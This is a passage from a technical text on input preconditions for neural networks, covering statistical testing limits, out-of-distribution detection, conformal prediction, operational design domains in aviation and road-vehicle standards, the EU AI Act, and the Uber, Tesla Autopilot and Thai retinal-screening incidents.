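Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that DeepInfer's rules cover only numerical features and fully connected layers, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. They suggest that other networks could first extract features from an image or text, and that DeepInfer could then derive bounds for the classifier that uses those features. They also warn that unrepresentative test data could make the verdicts inaccurate.

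Guessing a precondition can be a sensible first step if a check follows, as in PreBoxes. For ordinary programs, the tool PIE learns preconditions from examples, according to *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026). In *LLMs and Fuzzing in Tandem* (2025), language models write weakest preconditions for programs, guided by fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs. Like other testing, fuzzing can rarely prove that a precondition is correct, though it can expose a wrong one.

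DeepInfer's bounds could serve as guesses of this kind, because the bounds and the features' known ranges together form a box that a verifier can check. If both inputs in the two-output example lie between 0 and 5, the rule gives the box [1, 5] × [0, 5]. A verifier would find a counterexample such as (1, 5), and a tool like PreBoxes would divide the box and try again. It could arrive at the smaller box [2, 5] × [0, 1], which is a sufficient precondition because x₁ − x₂ is never below 1 there and x₁ + x₂ is never below 2.

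## Resemblance to the training data as a substitute

A team without a written precondition for its network often says informally that the network works on inputs like those in its training data. The team then does not have to define a road or a pedestrian, because the training examples take the place of a definition. Statisticians can define "like" exactly for the source of the inputs, but for a single input engineers have to use scores that measure its resemblance to the training data.

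### What test accuracy promises

Let D be a probability distribution over pairs of an input x and its correct output y. It describes the whole process that produces examples, including the streets, the camera and the time of day. The network's true error rate is

e = Pr(f(x) ≠ y), for (x, y) drawn from D

To estimate e, the team draws n test examples and counts the share ê that the network gets wrong. If the draws are independent of each other and of the training, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of this estimate:

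Pr(|ê − e| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

With 10,000 test examples, ê lies within 1.4 percentage points of e with probability at least 95%. The estimate applies to later use if the new inputs are also independent draws from D. This is the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption.

Deployed systems are often assumed to receive data that resemble their training data. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) write in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that this assumption "rarely holds in practice". For example, a self-driving car encounters new driving conditions, and a medical classifier receives data from patients at another hospital.

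The assumption describes a process, so no program can check it on one input. Suppose a sensor's readings in the training data followed a bell curve with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5. A new reading of 21 could come from the same process, or from a broken sensor that always reports 21. A reading of 40 is rare, but the original process will eventually produce one. Neither reading alone satisfies or violates the assumption, although a thousand readings of exactly 21 would be strong evidence against it. If a process has hard limits, a range check can detect readings that must have come from another source, but passing the check does not show that a reading came from D.

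The error rate is also an average over everything D produces. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows a person crossing the road in a wheelchair at night, and the network misses the person in every such image. If it makes no other mistakes, its accuracy is 99.99%. A test set of 10,000 images has a 37% chance of containing no such images, in which case the network scores 100%. A proof, by contrast, covers every input that meets its precondition, however rare.

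### Whether statistics are enough

One can object that people accept statistical evidence for safety elsewhere. Doctors prescribe medicines because of trials, and engineers choose bearings by their failure rates. If a system really fails only once in a billion hours, its passengers have no reason to care whether anyone wrote a precondition. Tests also cover things that a proof about a network leaves out, such as camera faults and whether the label is true. Even a proof needs statistics if nobody can ensure that all inputs meet P.

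The difficulty is the amount of testing. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Suppose each trial is an hour of driving and the requirement is at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. The test then needs 300 million hours without a failure. Driving day and night, one car would take about 34,000 years and 1,000 cars would take 34. A fleet of 100,000 could finish in four months, but the test would expose other road users to the system before it had passed. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the test would have to run more than 50% longer. Retraining produces a different function, so strictly the count starts again from zero.

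The trials must also be independent. A camera that takes 20 images a second records three million in 42 hours, and three million error-free trials would put the limit at one in a million. But if the scene changes only about once a minute, the recording contains roughly 2,500 independent trials, and the limit is 0.12%, 1,200 times as high.

Rare situations need to be counted separately. A network could make no errors on a million test images, but about 100 of those would show the night-time wheelchair crossings, so its failure rate for those crossings could still be 3%.

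The objection therefore holds for some systems. If a camera sorts bolts under fixed lighting and one mistake in 10,000 is acceptable, 30,000 independent tests without a mistake are enough, and a formal precondition would add little. The objection is much weaker for rare and fatal failures, because few teams can run enough trials before people depend on the system.

### When conditions shift

The 3/n limit applies to the process that supplied the test inputs. Suppose the inputs now come from a different distribution, D′, in which no kind of input is more than k times as common as before. If the correct answers have not changed, the new error rate satisfies

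e′ ≤ k × e

Near a hospital, for instance, wheelchair crossings might be ten times as common. If nothing else is more than ten times as common, the error rate is at most ten times as high. But if D′ includes inputs that D never produces, no value of k works, and the network could be wrong on all of those inputs.

Finding k requires a description of which kinds of input have become more common, but the appeal to training data was supposed to make describing the inputs unnecessary. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) make a related point about automated parking in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*. Changes in weather, lighting and road surface can quickly make safety evidence from the design stage obsolete, so they recalculate their confidence in the network from conditions measured during the drive.

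### Relationships between features

For tables of numbers, Fariha, Tiwari and colleagues (2020), in *Conformance Constraint Discovery*, look for arithmetic relationships that the training data obey. Their main example is a model trained to predict flight delays from daytime flights only. For all these flights,

arrival time − departure time − duration ≈ 0

For a flight that leaves at 14:30, lands at 18:20 and takes 230 minutes, the arrival time minus the departure time and the duration is 0. For an overnight flight that leaves at 22:30, lands at 06:10 and takes 458 minutes, the result is −1,438, because the clock resets at midnight. A program can flag this flight without knowing its delay or running the model.

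To find such relationships automatically, Fariha and colleagues use principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of the features and ranks them by how much they vary. Analysts usually keep the sums that vary most. Fariha and colleagues rely most on those that vary least, because a nearly constant sum gives a tight constraint. The method took a few seconds even on six million rows. The constraints can be hard to read, though. The one it found for flights was

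0.7 × arrival − 0.7 × departure − 0.14 × duration − 0.07 × distance ≈ 0

which mixes the clock relationship with the typical speed of an aircraft.

The reason to trust such constraints is that the training data are not enough to determine which of two formulas is right if both fit equally well. For example, a model could use the arrival time, or the departure time plus the duration. The two agree on every daytime flight, but for the overnight flight they give 370 and 1,808 minutes after midnight. Fariha and colleagues call an input unsafe if two functions the model could have learned both fit all the training data but disagree on that input. They prove that some constraint separates the unsafe inputs from the rest.

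If the true relationship is one of those functions, every function that fits the data perfectly is correct on the safe inputs. This guarantee depends on noise-free data and on the ideal constraint, which the method may not find. The method searches mainly for linear relationships, and Fariha and colleagues acknowledge that it can raise false alarms and miss failures.

In their test, daytime flights violated the constraints by 0.02% on average and overnight flights by 27.68%. The model's average error rose from 18.89 minutes for daytime flights to 80.54 minutes for overnight flights, and constraint violation correlated strongly with the size of the error. However, the researchers had built the shift into the experiment by training on daytime flights alone. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the researchers did not examine whether violations could identify individual predictions as right or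 wrong.

### Disagreement between layers

SelfChecker was designed for image classifiers and did poorly on DeepInfer's small yes-or-no networks. In *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021) based it on the observation that a network's inner layers sometimes indicate the right answer when its final layer does not.

For each layer and class, SelfChecker records the neurons' values on the training images and estimates how densely they cluster by placing a small bell curve on every recorded point and adding the curves up. For a new image, it takes each layer's prediction to be the class whose training images have the highest density at that image's values. If the predictions from at least half of the selected layers differ from the network's answer, SelfChecker works out an alternative answer from the layers and raises an alarm only if this also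 differs from the network's. In one example, a network labelled a handwritten 6 as a 1, while the predictions from its three layers were 1, 6 and 6.

Across ten combinations of network and image collection, SelfChecker flagged an average of 60.56% of the wrong predictions and 2.04% of the correct ones. On the CIFAR-10 test photographs, which the VGG-16 network labelled with 92.17% accuracy, SelfChecker caught 49.3% of the errors and rejected 1.16% of the correct answers. This reduced the error rate from 7.8% among all predictions to about 4.2% among those it accepted, a useful improvement, although it still accepted more than half of the errors.

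Xiao and colleagues state that SelfChecker assumes its training and validation data come from a distribution similar to that of the inputs it receives in use. Engineers who might hope to use the check in place of this assumption would therefore still rely on a version of it.

### Conformal prediction

In conformal prediction, the network returns a set of labels instead of one, and the method guarantees that the set contains the correct label with a chosen probability. Engineers first keep some labelled examples out of training. They then score each one by how badly the network did on it, for instance as 1 minus the probability it assigned to the correct label.

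Suppose there are 99 such examples and the target is 95%. The engineers sort the scores and call the 95th smallest q. For a new input, they include every label whose score would be at most q. If the new example is of the same kind as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. For n examples and an accepted risk α, q is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

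Pr(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds even for a bad network, which produces larger sets. It requires only that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 examples is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and cards from a shuffled pack are too, even though each card affects what can come next. Successive frames from a drive into fog are not exchangeable, because the foggy frames come last.

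In their survey of cyber-physical systems, Li and colleagues use conformal prediction to show that the stated confidence is no longer reliable once the runtime data stop following the distribution of the calibration data. Even without a shift, the 95% coverage is an average over all inputs. If night-time crossings make up less than 5% of the inputs, the prediction sets could miss the pedestrian in all of them and still meet the target.

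### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detectors reject an input if its familiarity score is too low. The simplest score is the largest probability from the classifier's softmax function, on the theory that a network is less decided about things it has not seen. Other detectors use the values v in the last hidden layer. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class,

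d(v) = min over c of (v − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ_c)

where μ_c is the average of those values over the training examples of class c, and Σ describes how the values vary within the classes. A deviation counts for more in a direction in which the training examples hardly vary.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), who did not write the survey, argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither score measures what its users want to know, which is whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. The softmax score measures how undecided the network is between its known labels, and the distance measures how unusual the hidden values are. An input from a different source can get ordinary results on both.

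Researchers trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so its hidden values for the two overlapped almost entirely. The distance score had an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the chance that a random familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than a random unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

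Error rates were also high for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Li and colleagues tested 14 of these networks with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. Detectors that used scores based on the network's output accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar images on average. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar and the detector accepts 60 of them. It would also reject 5%, or 495, of the 9,900 familiar inputs. Only 40 of its 535 alarms, or 7.5%, would be justified, and the fallback would have to handle all 535.

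Larger networks make unfamiliar images easier to detect, but the improvement with size is slow. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the networks' hidden values for both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. Even with the largest network, trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than five percentage points short of perfect.

Adding a class for "anything else" works if the examples in that class resemble the inputs the network later receives. One network was trained to separate keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It put bottles and cans in the extra class but did not reliably put hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines.

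Estimating how common an input is in the training data is also not enough to tell whether it came from a different source. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, one centred at 0 for the familiar data and one at 2 for the unfamiliar. The values 2 and −2 are equally rare in the familiar data, but 2 is about seven times as likely under the unfamiliar curve as under the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times less likely. How strongly a rare input suggests a different source depends on what that source produces, and the training data contain no information about that.

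### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not be a detector of wrong predictions. Examples exist for all four combinations:

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | 9,217 CIFAR-10 test photographs | 783 photographs from the same test set |
| Unfamiliar input | a long daytime flight | a dog labelled as a cat |

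The photographs are the ones VGG-16 classified in the SelfChecker experiment. They came from the same collection as the training images, so a perfect detector would accept all 10,000, including the 783 that the network misclassified. Xiao and colleagues report that the network was also confident in most of its mistakes, with 75% of its wrong predictions on CIFAR-10 having a softmax probability above 70%.

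The example of the long flight comes from Fariha and colleagues. A detector based on how common an input is may reject a long daytime flight if all the flights in the training data are short. The delay model still works well on that flight because the relationship between the times and the duration is unchanged. Rejecting such inputs triggers the fallback unnecessarily.

This also makes benchmarks harder to interpret. Li and colleagues tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Detectors accepted more than 95% of the sentence pairs from a second collection, SNLI, and each acceptance counted as a failure. But SNLI poses the same task with the same three answers, so accepting those pairs could be right if the model handles them correctly.

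Training a network to be unsure about unfamiliar images can make it worse at classifying images it should handle. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, this training lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images that still belonged to the known classes.

### When detection can be learned

Mathematical limits constrain what any detector, present or future, can learn from familiar examples alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved several impossibility theorems, and Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended them. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, can get arbitrarily close to the best detector available to it. The same algorithm must do so for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

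A detector of unfamiliar inputs can't be learned if the familiar and unfamiliar sources can be any pair. When the same input can come from either source, the best decision depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which can't be learned from familiar examples. Detection can remain unlearnable even when the sources don't overlap. Suppose the training examples are numbers between 0 and 2 and between 3 and 5. The gap between 2 and 3 could be part of the familiar range that the sample happened to miss, or it could be where the unfamiliar inputs lie, and the training examples would be the same either way.

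Fang and colleagues prove that a detector based on fully connected networks can learn to separate non-overlapping sources only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^1888 possible pictures with 784 pixels and 256 grey levels, so the result offers little practical help. The theorems are more favourable when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

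Garov and Chaudhuri soften some of these results by letting the number of examples needed vary from one distribution to another. Detection is then learnable if, for example, every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every possible familiar one. In that case, a detector that accepts only inputs within τ of a training example never accepts an unfamiliar one. Without a minimum distance or a comparable condition, detection can remain unlearnable even when the sources of familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. This result disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

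A program can check this rule on each input, but only if τ is known, and familiar examples alone are not enough to determine it. The accepted region can be large if unfamiliar inputs stay far from the training examples, but if they can come close, it shrinks to small neighbourhoods around those examples. Geng and colleagues found that neighbourhoods like these contained none of the MNIST test images.

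## Operating domains in safety standards and in deployed systems

Training examples do not show where a network stops working, so safety standards have engineers describe the intended conditions directly, for example "motorways in daylight without snow". Engineers call this description the operational design domain, a term from the car industry. The engineering society SAE International defines it in its standard J3016, quoted by Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system is "specifically designed to function". These can include limits on weather, place, time of day, traffic or road type.

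An operational design domain is a required precondition for a whole system. It describes the world, but verifying the network requires a condition on its numerical inputs.

### From the weather to the pixels

A camera turns the scene into an image, and software turns the image into a list of numbers. Engineers can therefore set conditions on three layers:

- the world, for example less than 0.25 centimetres of rain an hour
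- the sensor data, for example an image sharp enough to show lane markings
- the numbers the network receives, for example pixel values between 0 and 1

A condition can hold on one layer while another fails:

| Situation | Rain limit | Sharpness limit | Limits on the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drizzle, with a raindrop on the lens | met | broken | met |
| Downpour, with a camera behind a freshly wiped windscreen | broken | met | met |
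| Dry weather and a sharp image, but the software sends values from 0 to 255 | met | met | broken |

For the first row, suppose six neighbouring pixels across the edge of a lane marking have the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The raindrop spreads the light, so each pixel now shows the average of itself and its two neighbours, and the values become 0, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1. They still lie between 0 and 1 and still average 0.5, so neither a range check nor a brightness check detects the blur. The largest step between neighbours has fallen from 1 to 1/3, so setting a minimum for that largest step would detect the blur, but it would also reject a sharp picture of a road under fresh snow.

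A proof about the network covers only the last column. To rely on the proof in the rain, engineers must also show that permitted weather produces usable images, and that usable images produce numbers inside the region the proof covers. The second requirement is the scene-to-pixel problem, and both are among the assumptions that connect a proof to a running system.

Even on the world layer, precise limits can be wrong. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance wrote an operational design domain for a car that parks itself, with a unit and a range for each condition. Moderate rain, for instance, is 0.25 to 0.77 centimetres an hour, and the densest class of fog has a visibility below 60 metres. They then used decision trees to refine the limits from simulator runs, and some of the printed rules contradict each other. At 60 kilometres an hour in 1 centimetre of rain an hour, with the same light, fog and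 sun angle, one rule puts the car outside the domain and another puts it inside. In heavier rain, a visibility of 2,600 metres is inside the domain but one of 2,700 is outside, if fog is measured as visibility in metres, as in their list of limits. A reader can find these mistakes because the rules are written out, which would not be possible with a limit as vague as "works in normal weather".

### Aviation guidance

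In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work with them. In the paper, the operational domain applies to the whole system, and the operational design domain applies to the "AI/ML constituent", which is the trained model together with the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Applicants should define the parameters of the operational design domain and trace them to the operational domain.

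These parameters can describe the sensor as well as the world. EASA's examples include a camera's brightness and contrast, and blur caused by vibration. For computer vision, the paper says some parameters "will need a semantic approach", so applicants would have to define them by what the picture shows. EASA does not ask applicants to define the domain as a formula over pixels. Applicants should also write requirements for monitoring the domain during operation and for detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

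The constituent's domain may be smaller than the system's. EASA lets designers restrict the constituent's domain to the area where the model performs as required, and suggests that they could stop refining it once the model meets its performance targets. This is practical, but it mixes what the system needs with what the network can do. Suppose a network fails at dusk and its designers remove dusk from its domain. The network then meets its requirements throughout its domain, although it has not improved. If the aircraft still flies at dusk, the pilot or another component has to take over. Tracing the domain's parameters back to the system's domain helps an assessor notice the gap.

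*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a machine-learning function for take-off with two parameters, altitude and Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound). The constituent's domain covers altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet and Mach numbers from 0 to 0.4. There are too few data from below sea level to train a network, so the network's domain starts at 0 feet. A take-off from Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, about 11 feet below sea level, would be inside the constituent's domain but outside the network's. The surrounding software would have to recognise and handle this case.

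The upper speed limit could also be too low. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so if the designers meant to include them, they would discover in service that a requirement was missing.

A program can check these ranges with four comparisons, but Kaakai and colleagues name two kinds of bad input that would pass:

- An "inlier" is faulty data that happens to fall inside the domain. For example, 5,000 metres is 16,404 feet, which is above the altitude limit, but software that mistakes metres for feet reads 5,000 feet and accepts it.
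- A "novelty" is inside the domain only because the description lacks a parameter. An aircraft with ice on its wings can have a permitted altitude and speed, and no check on those two numbers will detect the ice.

Showing that the evidence covers the whole domain is harder still. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) read EASA's guidelines as requiring proof that no critical gaps exist. Ten parameters, each split into only five bands, give about 9.8 million combinations. Testing each combination once would still leave most values within each band untested. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) adds that EASA provides "only limited guidance" on turning assumptions about the system's operation into evidence about the trained component.

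EASA describes the objectives in its concept paper as a first set to help applicants prepare; they are not law. At first, EASA will accept only applications whose machine-learning components stay below the two highest levels of criticality. In June 2026, it opened a proposed third issue for comment, which adds advanced automation and further techniques such as reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026).

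Binding rules are also still at the proposal stage. In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. It planned a second proposal for 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggested questions that regulators could ask applicants. These include where the boundaries of the intended domain lie and what the system should not be used for, and an applicant could answer both in ordinary prose.

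SAE International and EUROCAE, which develops European standards for aviation electronics, are jointly writing a more detailed standard, ARP6983/ED-324. Kaakai and colleagues describe their domain analysis as one of the standard's cornerstones. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presents a draft that covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in use, and it excludes the two highest levels of criticality. A first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The two bodies were then aiming to publish in June 2026, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

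*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model. The FAA has its own list of characteristics that applicants should define and support with evidence. It classes the model's output on inputs outside the operational design domain as "unintended behavior", and expects the data used to build the model to cover all valid input values. This comes closer to a condition on the network's inputs, but data covering a range of inputs does not necessarily prove what the network does between the examples.

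The FAA and Collins Aerospace have agreed on a way to certify one neural network, which recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins, which made the network, described its operational design domain, training data and test results. They deliberately chose a low-criticality function, in which the pilot always decides whether to follow the advice. The agreement shows that a stated domain can form part of an approval, but it offers little guidance for a network that flies the aircraft.

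### Standards for cars and for neural networks

Several standards for road vehicles also start from the operating environment. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with harm from a system that has no fault but is inadequate for the situation. Developers look for "triggering conditions", such as a low sun that dazzles the camera. They classify scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless, and try to shrink the known and unknown hazardous groups. Nobody can list the unknown scenarios, so the final decision depends on evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

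ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this work to AI components in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue more quickly than a full standard. Developers following it refine the definition of the component's input space, which can combine numbers with descriptions of scenes, and derive safety requirements for the model and its data.

UL 4600, first published in 2020 and in its third edition by 2023, covers autonomous products such as driverless cars. Its central requirement is a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. The safety case must define the operational design domain and what the vehicle does if it leaves that domain. The domain is therefore a precondition with a fallback, but both apply to the vehicle rather than to any one network in it.

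Researchers at the University of York published AMLAS in 2021 as a method for writing the part of such an argument that concerns a machine-learning component. Developers translate the system's safety requirements into requirements for the component, such as a given accuracy across a defined range of lighting. They then justify the data, the training and the tests, and plan how to monitor their assumptions once the system is in use. An engineer could include a proved precondition as evidence, but the method does not require one.

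The closest match to a formal precondition is in ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), a standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It defines a domain as a set of possible inputs characterised by attributes of the environment. The standard requires that these attributes be clearly defined ("shall") but only recommends that they be bounded in the robustness specification ("should").

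The standard's example of a domain is far from a simple set of numeric ranges. A face-detection system needs faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, with more than 70% of the face visible. Software can measure the size of a face only after finding it, and to measure the visible share it must also estimate what is hidden. Performance also degrades gradually as the camera moves above or below the face, so the domain has no natural boundary in that direction. The standard's definition of an attribute also allows qualitative properties that a person has to judge.

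Under ISO/IEC 24029-2, users can ask whether a network is stable on a given domain, or "what is the largest stable domain?" Tools such as PreBoxes and PREMAP try to answer the second question. The standard also notes that meaningful input values are easier to define for aircraft collision avoidance than for inputs whose individual features have no meaning, such as pixels. The standard is voluntary, and its method matters only to teams that choose to attempt a proof.

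### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, places duties on both the provider of a high-risk system and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 10 requires the provider's training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and to reflect the particular setting in which people will use the system, to the extent that its purpose requires. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must include, "when appropriate, specifications for the input data". Article 26 requires a deployer that controls the input data to ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

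These duties resemble a contract between client and supplier, because the provider states what the system needs and the deployer has to supply it. However, the words "when appropriate" may allow the provider to omit the specification, and the Act does not prescribe its form. "Use colour photographs taken with an approved camera" is an input specification, but it is far too vague for a verifier to use. Representativeness is a property of a whole dataset, so it does not determine whether an individual input is acceptable.

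The Act applies to aviation and road vehicles mainly through those sectors' own laws. EASA notes that Article 108 amends Europe's basic aviation regulation, which is why the agency is writing its own specifications. The Act's obligations take effect in phases, and those for high-risk systems did not yet apply in October 2026.

Neither the published standards described here nor the AI Act requires a formal precondition on the numbers a network receives. They mostly call for an operating domain described in real-world terms, suitable data and some means of handling departures from the domain. That may be sensible for camera images, since nobody knows how to write a formal precondition for them. Regulators could demand much more for a network with five measured inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks.

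### A pedestrian away from a crossing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle under automated control killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

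The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 miles an hour (71 km/h). That was far enough away to stop. But the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary, and predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would continue along it. So it repeatedly failed to predict that she would keep walking into the car's path.

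The NTSB found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software assigned pedestrians a goal, such as crossing the road, only if they were near a crossing. Elsewhere it could still predict a pedestrian's path from her observed movement, but only while it continued to recognise her as a pedestrian. If her label kept changing, the effect was much the same as assuming that nobody would cross there.

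In this case the precondition was missing. The road was part of Uber's test route, and people could walk across it anywhere, but the prediction software worked properly only if pedestrians used crossings or kept a stable label. A contract between the classifier and the prediction software would have exposed the second condition, because the classifier did not guarantee a stable label. Proving a precondition for the classifier alone would not have been enough, because the faulty assumptions were in the software that used its labels.

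Other safeguards failed too. The software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact and then, by design, delayed braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving and relied on the human operator as the fallback, but she was looking at her phone.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and inadequate safety culture as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and the pedestrian's impairment and crossing location. A written precondition might have drawn attention to the weakness in the design, but it could not have replaced an attentive operator or a working brake.

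### Autopilot on a road with cross traffic

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and adjusts its speed, but the driver must supervise it. In March 2019 a driver in Delray Beach, Florida, switched it on about ten seconds before his car hit the trailer of a lorry crossing the highway. Neither he nor the system braked or steered away. The car was travelling at about 69 miles an hour (111 km/h), and the crash killed him.

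The NTSB's 2020 report, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, which came from relying too much on the automation. It found that Tesla had contributed by designing a system that allowed the driver to stop paying attention and by not limiting the system's use to the conditions for which it was designed. The NTSB also criticised the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), for having no way to check that manufacturers set such limits.

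Tesla had described the kinds of road on which drivers should use Autopilot but did not enforce this precondition, and the software also worked on other roads. The NTSB had already recommended automatic limits in 2017, after a similar fatal crash with a crossing lorry in Williston, Florida. Tesla replied that such limits do not suit a driver-assistance system, because the driver decides where to use it.

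That reply makes the driver the client who must ensure that the precondition holds. It might be reasonable if drivers knew the limits and stayed alert, but the crash happened because one driver did not. A car with satellite navigation and a suitable map can also enforce the precondition itself, without analyzing camera images, by looking up whether the road has cross traffic. General Motors already restricted its Super Cruise system to mapped highways in this way.

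In April 2024, NHTSA completed a much larger investigation of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was reportedly in use. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role, and described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. Its main criticism was that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, which would be a problem even on roads where its use was permitted. The crash count alone does not show whether Autopilot crashed more often than human drivers, because that comparison requires the distance driven.

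Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings and controls through a software update. Crashes continued after the update, so NHTSA opened another inquiry in April 2024 to assess whether the changes were adequate.

### An image check in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so nurses in Thailand photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to specialists, who may take weeks to reply. Google developed a neural network that assesses the pictures within minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed its use and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*.

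The system rejected pictures that did not meet its quality standard, to reduce the risk of a wrong assessment. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 pictures, or 21%. This enforced the precondition at the layer of sensor data, but it made screening harder for patients and nurses. A patient with a rejected picture had to see a specialist, often at another place on another day, even if nothing else suggested a problem, and could lose a day's work. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected slightly blurred pictures that they could read themselves.

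The nurses' complaint suggests that the check was stricter than a person needed, but does not show that the network would have assessed the rejected pictures correctly. To test this, researchers would have to run the network on those pictures and compare its answers with specialists'. If it were right on most of them, the quality standard would be a sufficient precondition with low coverage, and the developers could relax it. Otherwise, accepting the pictures would spare patients an inconvenient referral but risk a missed diagnosis.

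Besides the quality check, slow internet connections also held up the queue, because the pictures had to be sent online. A better precondition would not have prevented these delays. One clinic lost its connection for two hours and screened only half as many patients as usual that day.

Much of the poor image quality came from rooms that were too bright. Retinal photographs come out best when the pupils are wide, which requires darkness, and only two of the clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken. During the study, the researchers changed the fallback for rejected pictures so that a specialist would review them together with the patient's medical records. Rejection no longer led to automatic referral.
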